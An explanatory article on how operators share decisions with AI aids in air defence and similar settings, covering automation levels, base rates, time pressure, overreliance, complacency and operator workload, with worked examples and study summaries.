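# Human-AI decision making under time pressure and against an opponent

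## How people and AI share a decision, and what hurry and hostility add

In human-AI decision making, a person shares a judgement with a computer system that gathers evidence, interprets it, proposes an answer or carries the answer out. Radiologists, fraud investigators and soldiers work this way. Air defence combines three conditions that make sharing a decision harder: the person has only seconds to decide, other cases are waiting, and there is an opponent, meaning a person or group who adapts their behaviour to make the joint decision fail.

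Suppose an air defence operator's radar picks up 1,000 contacts in one hour. Five are hostile, and most of the rest are airliners, friendly aircraft, birds and weather. The operator must label each contact friendly, unknown or hostile and decide which ones to fire on. The operator has an average of 3.6 seconds per contact, so software screens all 1,000 first and flags the ones that resemble an attack.

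"Operator" here means anyone who shares a decision with the machine, including a nurse or a network analyst. An AI aid recommends, ranks, filters or explains, but leaves the final act to the operator. In supervisory control, the software acts by itself while the operator watches and steps in when needed.

Air defence crews moved towards supervisory control over several decades. In the gun era, crews found targets by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, *The Human Side of Automation*, Army Research Laboratory, 2005). Missiles were too expensive to use that way. From the mid-1950s, crews had to choose which unit should fire one or two missiles at which target, and computers gradually took over more of that choice. The Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, built decision logic into the weapon itself. Operators now manage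 a pool of resources instead of fighting one threat at a time. Hawley and colleagues warn that people in this new role tend to lose their grasp of the situation and the skills they would need to take over from the computers.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to divide such a decision into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. At the console, gathering covers the radar sweep and the radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Interpreting means using position, speed and that reply to label each contact. Choosing means deciding which contact to engage and with which weapon, and acting is the launch.

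A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Before the four stages were proposed, Sheridan and Verplank had drawn up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents by risk, still traces its levels to that scale. In the version that Hawley and colleagues reproduce, the computer gives no help at level 1. It suggests a single action at level 4, carries out its suggestion if the operator approves at level 5, and gives the operator a limited time to object before acting at level 6. At level 10, it does everything and ignores the operator.

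Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne air defence system, combines several ways of dividing decisions between crew and machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its modes. The crew can identify every radar track by hand or switch on rules that assign identities automatically. Another rule deletes tracks that look like weather clutter. In one setting, the system picks out threatening targets and leaves the firing to the crew. In the most automatic setting, it fires on anything that meets set parameters unless a person stops it.

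The rule that software uses to remove clutter from the display is easy to overlook. If the software wrongly removes a track, the operator cannot correct the mistake because they cannot see the track. Software can therefore make a good part of the decision even when a person decides whether to fire.

The model's four stages are a sound way to describe what a machine does at a given console, but a weaker guide to what the person beside it will then do. In a reply to comments by the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move from artificial tasks towards the problems of real operating environments.

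### Approving, vetoing and setting limits in advance

An operator with the power of approval must act before the system can, for example by pressing a button to allow a launch. Under a veto, the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If the operator sets limits in advance, such as an area, a period and a minimum speed, the system acts within them without further approval.

US policy uses different phrases for roughly the same arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treats a human as "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human is "on the loop" when operators can monitor the weapon and halt it, and "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. These categories match the arrangements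 only loosely, since the directive counts some "fire and forget" missiles as in the loop because a person picked the target, and the most automatic Aegis setting combines preset limits with a veto.

In practice, the roles differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If another contact distracts the operator for twenty seconds, a system that needs approval keeps the missile on its launcher while a real attacker comes twenty seconds closer. If the operator has only a veto, the system launches the missile, and the operator loses the chance to save the target if it was an airliner. A veto is therefore useful only to the extent that the operator has the time and attention to use it. Preset limits let people make the judgement more calmly, before the contacts arrive, but whoever sets them has to foresee the cases, and an opponent may work out what the limits are.

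A system's accuracy does not determine the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The American military is reconsidering its own choice of role. Bloomberg reporters reviewed joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a human initiating actions in current practice and AI initiating them "with human monitoring" in future systems. In the terms above, that is a step from approval towards veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

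The directive on autonomous weapons is also due to be updated, as ordered by a presidential memo in June, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that this does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that judgement about how, when, where and why to use it can be enough.

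### What a flag is worth

Hostile and harmless contacts sometimes look alike. An airliner may stray off course, and a bomber may fly like an airliner. Signal detection theory represents the evidence as two overlapping distributions, one for threats and one for everything else. The software flags any contact whose evidence falls on the threat side of a decision threshold. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the four possible outcomes: a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection.

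The hit rate is the share of real threats that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that it flags. The share of flags that are real threats depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are threats. At the console, the base rate is 5 in 1,000.

If the software has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags an average of 4.75 of the 5 hostile contacts and 49.75 of the 995 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the roughly 55 flags the operator sees are real. The absence of a flag is far more informative, since each of the roughly 945 unflagged contacts has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being hostile.

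People reliably misjudge what a positive test result means when the condition is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do. Axelsson also found this result surprising.

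Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it does not change how well the software tells the two groups apart, which researchers call sensitivity. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between their centres. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations. For a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, d′ is 3.29. The following results are for an hour at the console with d′ held at 3.29 and only the threshold changed.

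| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags in the hour | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 99% | 17% | about 172 | 3% |
| As in the example | 95% | 5% | about 55 | 9% |
| Stricter | 83% | 1% | about 14 | 30% |

The stricter setting gives the operator about 40 fewer flags but leaves one attacker in six unflagged. Even at the strictest setting in the table, most flags are false. The best setting depends on how much harm each error does, and in air defence both can kill people. Only better sensors or software can reduce both errors together, because they reduce the overlap between the two spreads.

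### Four ways to rely on a machine badly

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, as when an operator fires on a flagged contact that turns out to be an airliner. Underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, as when an operator ignores a correct flag on a bomber after forty false flags in a row.

Operators may not notice their own underreliance, because most of the flags they dismiss are false. An operator who dismissed all 55 flags unread would be right about 50 times, but would let through every attacker that the software had caught. Drawing on research in power stations, paper mills and large ships, Axelsson judged that most operators will have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Among these flags, about nine in ten are false. Axelsson was extrapolating, because nobody had yet tested this on people watching for computer intrusions.

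Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. An operator with this habit accepts the label "hostile" without looking at the altitude and route, which would have shown an airliner climbing out of a civil airport. The operator can also miss events that the machine doesn't flag. Kahn and colleagues call the first kind of mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. They define automation bias more broadly, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, but the narrower sense is useful because it separates the habit from its result. An operator who never checks is still right whenever the machine is right, so the habit goes unnoticed until the machine fails.

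Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Rarely checking a system that almost never fails is a sensible use of time, so rare checks alone don't show complacency. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

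### Bad luck does not study the defence

All of these errors can occur without an opponent, but an opponent can also push the hit rate far below its measured value. The software at the console misses 5% of hostile contacts, and those misses may not be random. Suppose they are all slow aircraft flying along a civil air route. If hostile contacts arrived by chance, one in twenty would be such an aircraft. An opponent who has discovered the weakness sends only those aircraft, and the hit rate for that night falls to zero although the software has not changed. A hit rate measured on past cases predicts future performance only if the cases are selected without regard to whether the software will detect them.

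The opponent also responds to repairs. If the crew adds a rule that flags slow aircraft on the civil route, birds and weather won't change in response, but an opponent who sees an attack fail will try a different one. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which is much harder than scoring well on a fixed set of recordings.

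An opponent can also exploit the people who respond to alarms instead of fooling the software. Axelsson cites security lore from 1948 that a burglar should try to get round an alarm during a building's normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms will be slack about a real one. The staff have learned to take alarms less seriously, and detection software that learns has the same weakness. Axelsson notes that an attacker may be able to teach it to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

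Hurry and hostility affect the operator's decision through time, attention, trust and the opponent's actions. Fifty-five flags in an hour leave about 65 seconds for each, which might be enough to check a route and an altitude if the flags were evenly spaced. They are not, and the operator also has to answer a radio and watch other screens, so attention runs out before time does. The operator's trust grows when a flag proves true and shrinks when one proves false, and this affects how the operator treats the next flag. An opponent can exploit time, attention and trust at once, by crowding the attack into a single minute, by staging a distraction in another sector, or by flying harmlessly along the same route every night until the crew stops looking.

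## How time pressure changes what people do with AI advice

With 65 seconds for each flag, an air defence operator can look up a route and an altitude before deciding. With ten seconds, the operator has to check less evidence, leave some flags unread or accept the software's advice. In experiments, people often accept the software's advice more readily under a deadline, though not in every task. Some of them are right to do so, even when they know the software makes mistakes.

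### Evidence, boundary and starting point

Psychologists explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. A person choosing between two answers adds up noisy evidence over time. The total tends to move towards the correct answer, with random fluctuations, and the person answers when it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), a study of how expectations of AI affect the people using it, lists three parameters for the basic model. The drift rate is the speed of gathering information, the distance between the boundaries reflects how much evidence the person requires, and the non-decision time covers perception and hand movement.

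Under a deadline, people demand less evidence, which the model represents by moving the boundaries closer together. Suppose that a person reaches 80% accuracy in 40 seconds on average and spends nearly all of that time gathering evidence. The average time is proportional to (2p − 1) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, so the same person would need about 16 seconds for 70% accuracy and about 85 seconds for 90%. Early seconds add far more accuracy than late ones, so hurrying a little lowers accuracy only slightly.

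Advice can move the starting point. If an AI aid labels a contact hostile, the operator can begin partway to the "hostile" boundary and needs less further evidence to finish there. The log odds give the size of a sensible head start. The boundary for 80% accuracy lies at ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39. Advice that is right 60% of the time is worth ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, which is 29% of the way. Advice that is right 85% of the time is worth 1.73, which is already past the boundary, so a person content with 80% accuracy has no reason to look at the evidence at all. (This assumes that the person knows the AI's accuracy and that its mistakes are unrelated to the person's own.)

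Now keep the head start for the 60% AI fixed and change only the deadline.

| Accuracy the person settles for | Average time without advice | Average time with advice | Gives the AI's wrong answer, without seeing it | Gives the AI's wrong answer, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 s | 36 s | 20% | 33% |
| 70% | 16 s | 12 s | 30% | 56% |

People in a hurry follow wrong advice much more often, even if they don't trust the AI more. They decide on less evidence, so the same initial lean toward the AI's answer makes up a larger share of what they need to reach a decision. Total accuracy stays at 80% or 70%, because the advice prevents as many errors when it is right as it causes when it is wrong, and the person saves about four seconds per case. A rise in overreliance under a deadline therefore does not prove that people are reasoning badly.

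Van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, fitted the model to the choices of 74 people who judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, as in the calculation above. Given enough time, people leaned away from the 60% AI's advice, although its accuracy justified a slight lean towards it. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not increase reliance on the 80% AI. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

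The starting point may matter less when people choose whom to ask. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted a similar model to choices between AI and human informants in 30 situations. The starting point was 0.52 (0.5 is neutral) for both knowledge and social questions. The drift was towards the AI for knowledge questions and towards the human for social ones, so people's preferences came almost entirely from the situation rather than from an initial bias.

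### When following without checking pays

Suppose a person has 20 minutes and more cases than they can finish. Working alone at 40 seconds a case and 80% accuracy, they handle 30 cases and get 24 right and 6 wrong. If they follow an AI that is 85% accurate, at 5 seconds a case, they handle 240 and get 204 right and 36 wrong. Following the AI adds 180 correct answers and 30 errors, so it is better unless an error does more than six times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

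An opponent then finds a way to cut the AI's accuracy to 60%. Following the AI now gives 144 right answers and 96 wrong ones. That is 120 more right answers than working alone, but also 90 more wrong ones, so the limit falls from 6 to about 1.3. This is enough to turn following the AI from a good habit into a bad one, even though the AI is still more accurate than a coin toss. At five seconds a case, the person also sees very little that would reveal the change.

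The example's result depends on the endless queue. If only 30 cases arrive in the 20 minutes, checking them all gives 24 right answers. Following the AI's advice gives 25.5 on average with the 85% AI but only 18 with the 60% AI. With the weakened AI, checking is then better however serious an error is, because the time saved by following has no use. The example also counts an unhandled case as zero, which suits a clerk better than an air defence crew. An attacker that nobody examines still arrives, which strengthens the case for speed.

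Someone who forms a judgement first must still decide how readily to switch when the AI disagrees. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the resulting accuracy as pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh, where p is the person's accuracy alone, q is the AI's accuracy, h is the rate at which the person accepts correct advice, and f is the rate at which they accept incorrect advice. A person who is 80% accurate alone and accepts 70% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice would be right 87% of the time with the 85% AI, better than either alone. With the 60% AI, the same person would be right 76% of the time, worse than without help. Because the person's habits are the same in both cases, judging their willingness to switch requires knowing how accurate the AI is at that moment.

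### Advice before or after a first judgment

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules leading from symptoms to medicines, sometimes through an intermediate symptom. The best medicine scored one point, and a medicine that worked but covered fewer symptoms scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the half-point medicine 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave an intermediate symptom as the reason for its recommendation.

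One group saw the recommendation together with the case. Another answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these three conditions. There was no opponent. More aliens were always waiting, and time pressure came from a clock for the whole shift and a 60-second timer for each alien. The timer turned orange and then red, but people could keep working after it ran out.

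In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on every other shift. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or second-best. Among people who saw the advice first, the overreliance rate was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The design may have hidden an effect of time pressure, because people who had worked under the timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared.

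In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants therefore worked a single 20-minute shift in one condition. Each result below gives the figure without timers first, then the figure with timers.

| What people saw | Seconds per case | Accuracy score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86, then 44 | 66%, then 51% | none possible |
| Advice with the case | 76, then 41 | 77%, then 74% | 41%, then 59% |
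| Advice after a first answer | 79, then 55 | 79%, then 76% | 36%, then 44% |
| Random mix | 76, then 54 | 73%, then 73% | 50%, then 44% |

Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the case (p = 0.008). Under the timers, participants who saw the advice with the case followed more bad advice than those who answered before seeing it. They were also faster, and their accuracy was about the same. At the average speeds in the table, they would score about 22 points in 20 minutes and lose about 8, while people who answered first would score about 17 and lose about 5. By the reasoning of the previous example, seeing the advice with the case is better unless an error does more than about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is often true in a hospital or an air defence unit.

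Some people overrelied on the AI throughout. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad advice, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. Only the group that overrelied less was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without AI. This comparison is partly circular because following bad advice lowers accuracy by definition, but much the same pattern appeared when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first half and measured their accuracy in the second.

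The difference lasted for 20 minutes on one kind of puzzle, which is not enough to call it a trait. Neither the Big Five personality scores nor a measure of how much people enjoy thinking predicted it reliably. In the first experiment, behaviour in an untimed opening shift did not predict behaviour in the later shifts, so watching an operator work without time pressure may reveal little about how they behave under it. An exploratory analysis suggests it would be useful to identify heavy followers. On hard puzzles under the timers, heavy followers in the mixed group scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other participants gained no such advantage from answering first and mostly took longer.

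When people give an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, a deadline can limit either their first look at the evidence or their final decision. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the two separately. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task. People generally stuck to their initial responses, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. A person who has already answered needs time to weigh the AI's suggestion and change their answer, and keeps the original if time runs out.

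### Extra seconds and the pull of a wrong answer

People who see a number or an answer first tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), treat it as a distortion of Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the odds from the evidence and the odds from the AI's answer. An anchored person raises the AI's term to a power greater than one, which gives it too much weight. They also draw on an explanation that makes anchoring less of an error, in which adjusting away from an anchor takes effort and people stop once further accuracy is no longer worth the time.

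In one study, 47 online participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a course. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but in the test it was right only 58% of the time. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had deliberately reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. They faced no queue or opponent and could not move on until the time ran out, so following the AI saved no time. People with 10 seconds apparently had not finished working out why the AI was wrong.

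A second experiment, with 479 people, used this to set a rule for dividing time between cases. Participants got 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. The rule made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 61% under the rule, 61.5% when every case got equal time and 61.9% when people worked alone. The rule also seemed to make people trust the AI less, since they agreed with it less often on its confident cases than people who had equal time for every case.

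When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people given 25 seconds got 62% of cases right without its advice and 37.5% when they saw its answer. Telling them that the AI's confidence was low raised this to 43.8%, still far below the 62% without advice. Extra time therefore reduced the influence of a wrong answer in the small experiment, but most of that influence remained in the large one.

### Professionals against the clock

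Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They had no other tasks and no opponent.

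The researchers measured reliance by how far each final estimate had moved from the person's own earlier estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown (p = 0.017). They also counted how often a wrong AI estimate moved someone from the right side to the wrong side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under the countdown, but with only 19 cases per condition and a wide spread, the increase could easily be chance.

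The rise in reliance also calls for some caution, because the measure counts any movement from the earlier estimate. Experts who look at the same image two weeks apart will not always give the same number. If time pressure makes their estimates less consistent, the score can rise even when they ignore the AI. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how much of the movement was ordinary inconsistency.

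The AI reduced the average error. However, it did more harm than good near the threshold, where 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the right side after correct advice and 38 moved the other way after incorrect advice. Professionals with more experience relied on it less.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the same team examined these data for confirmation bias. Professionals gave more weight to an AI estimate when it was close to their own mistaken estimate. The countdown weakened this tendency, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The coefficient linking closeness to weight fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them. An air defence crew that did the same would lose one of the checks that disagreement normally provides.

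In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds, with or without an AI recommendation. Any recommendation came after they had read the scenario and before they decided. The scenarios contained enemies, but no opponent adapted to what the participants did.

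Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues had expected a shorter time limit to make people rely more on the AI and to change their decisions, but the only effect on attack rates they report is that of scenario type. Attack rates test this expectation only roughly, because the effects of bad advice to attack and bad advice to hold fire could cancel out. The paper gives no figure for how often participants followed wrong advice.

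Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15, so they still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues also describe a study by Tatasciore and Loft that measured reliance more directly. People who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

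### Money, explanations and chatbots

Financial penalties can put people under pressure, as deadlines do. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task at which people do little better than chance. The workers answered, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Workers earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each error, and in another they earned the bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds.

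The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, with almost no change in accuracy. The time limit lowered accuracy. Under it, people who were given explanations were worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, although the time limit did not significantly predict either measure in the statistical model. Falls in both would mean that hurried people were less able to tell good advice from bad (lower sensitivity, in signal detection terms), regardless of their general willingness to accept advice. They used only about 20 of the 30 seconds available.

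Some of these workers saw explanations written by ChatGPT, which could write one for either label on the same review. Without added pressure, workers who saw these explanations made better use of advice, but both kinds of pressure eliminated the gain in accepting correct advice. A fluent explanation is a poor safeguard under time pressure because it takes time to read and more time to question.

Chatbots also help with longer work that has no single right answer. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision on a company's settlement offer. Participants had access to a chatbot for the first third of the session, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since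 replaced several times.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot during the first third of the time averaged 3.8 points on their essays, and those who never had it averaged 2.75. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who worked without it. Extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began on their own but did little for those who began with the chatbot. The researchers found no case of the chatbot misreporting a document in their tests, and no opponent fed it false documents, so the experiment measures the effect of early help only when that help is accurate.

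### Why the results disagree

The order of advice accounts for some of the conflict between these results. People who run out of time are left with whichever answer came first, either the AI's if it was already on the screen or their own if they answered before seeing it. The same deadline can therefore raise reliance on the AI among Swaroop and colleagues' participants and lower it among Cao and colleagues'.

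Tasks also differ in what counts as reliance. A pathologist who moves an estimate from 30% to 34% after seeing the AI's advice counts as relying on it even if no decision changes, but an operator who must either fire or hold fire can only keep or reverse a choice. Whether more reliance helps also depends on the quality of the AI. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* cites work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. The time pressure corrected their underreliance, but the same change would have counted as overreliance if the aid had often been wrong.

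Rosbach and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Salatino and colleagues cite the same study for a different finding, that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both descriptions can be true, because people can follow a lot of bad advice and still follow less of it when hurried.

Penalties for errors in laboratory studies are small. In Haduong and Smith's harshest condition, participants lost 80 cents for an error and earned 50 cents for a correct answer, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio is far higher for an operator who might shoot down an airliner, so the operator has much more reason to check the AI's advice.

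The penalty for ignoring the AI varies just as widely. In the student-prediction experiments, people had to wait out the full time whatever they answered, so checking the AI's advice didn't delay them. In the alien clinic, every extra second on one patient kept another waiting. Working at an air defence console is similar to working in the clinic, except that the operator cannot finish one contact before turning to the next.

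## How many tasks one person can watch

While an air defence operator examines one contact, others keep moving, new flags appear and somebody calls on the radio. Some of these tasks combine better than others. Listening to the radio interferes only a little with reading a map, but reading a second map interferes a lot, because both maps need the operator's eyes and the same kind of thinking. Switching between maps also takes time, because the operator has to work out what has changed since the last look.

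An operator with several displays has to limit how often they look at each one, and people look less often at a machine that rarely fails. Suppose each failure of an automated system shows on a display for 20 seconds and a glance takes 2 seconds. An operator who glances every 20 seconds catches every failure and spends a tenth of their time doing so. Glancing once a minute takes only a thirtieth of their time but catches about a third of the failures. If the system fails once a month, glancing once a minute may still be the better habit rather than complacency, because other things on the console go wrong more often.

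### Complacency when other tasks compete

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that people miss more of a machine's failures in these conditions. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

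After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they had other work to do. The experiment had no opponent. It counted missed failures but not how often people looked at the routine, so it cannot show whether they looked too seldom or divided their attention reasonably.

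Parasuraman and Manzey built a general account on such findings in 2010. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, say this account attributes both complacency and automation bias to attention, with overload as a main cause, especially when the automation is reliable and performs much of the task. If so, automation that reduces workload should also make people less likely to over-rely on it. In a rival account, tired people lower their standards to save effort, so they should rely on the machine more as the hours pass, even when they have little to do.

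Busy operators may also track an automated system's performance less closely and rely on what they already believed about it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises this possibility, though participants in that study only had to classify vessels. An operator who did this could keep trusting a machine for some time after it had become worse.

### Do taller trees fall harder?

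If reliable automation draws attention away, automating more of a job should help while the automation works and hurt when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened their performance when the automation failed. They acknowledge that few of those studies used real operators in realistic settings.

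Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model's prediction that more automation makes operators worse at handling failures. Crews of expert operators used automation to run test procedures on a pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

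Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck while the support system kept working, and a working support system should help people deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness measure covered which readings mattered but not their current values, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack model.

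The objection about the valve is strong, although Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model. It means the nuclear study is evidence only about whether a working aid helps experts with a fault elsewhere. We still don't know whether experts suffer as much as laboratory participants when the aid itself fails. The answer matters a great deal for air defence, where the operators are trained and an opponent tries to defeat the aid.

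### How many vehicles one operator can run

Designers of drones and robots often want to know how many vehicles one person can supervise. The usual estimate is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably by itself, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it running acceptably again. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can serve four other drones while the first one flies, for a total of five.

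This is an upper limit because it assumes the operator switches instantly between drones. If the operator needs 5 seconds to remember what a drone was doing, each visit takes 20 seconds instead of 15, and the formula gives 60 ÷ 20 + 1, or 4. If remembering takes 15 seconds, it gives 3.

The formula also assumes that the drones ask for help one at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. The following figures use the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds, but the individual times vary at random (exponentially, in the standard model) and switching takes no time.

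| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s |
| 6 | 88% | 27 s |

With five drones, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet each drone waits an average of 19 seconds each time it needs help. That delay is acceptable for a surveillance drone, which can circle while it waits, but not for a missile approaching the point where it must turn.

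An experiment with simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles supports the idea of a ceiling. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) reports that operators did significantly worse, and knew less about the situation, with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared slowly or quickly. Air traffic controllers who give only high-level instructions also perform worse with more than about 16 aircraft. By the formula, one person can control 12 missiles if each can fly alone for 11 times as long as it takes to redirect it. Cummings and colleagues warn that the saturation point depends on the task, the level of automation, the tempo and the operator's training, so the limit is not always 16. The targets in the experiment did not adapt to what the operators did.

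### A queue of alerts

Alerts pile up in the same way. Suppose 120 alerts arrive every hour and each takes 40 seconds to examine. That is 80 minutes of work per hour, so the operator reads 90 alerts and leaves 30 unread. After four hours, 120 alerts are waiting, and an operator who reads them in order of arrival will take 80 minutes to reach a new one. If the operator always opens the newest alert first, many of the older ones will never be read.

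Utilisation is the work arriving per hour divided by the work the operator can do per hour. Here it is 133%, but delays become long well before utilisation reaches 100%. If alerts arrive at random and the time each one needs varies widely, the average wait is 40 seconds × u ÷ (1 − u), where u is utilisation.

| Utilisation | Alerts per hour | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
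| 50% | 45 | 40 s |
| 80% | 72 | 2 min 40 s |
| 90% | 81 | 6 min |
| 95% | 85 or 86 | about 13 min |

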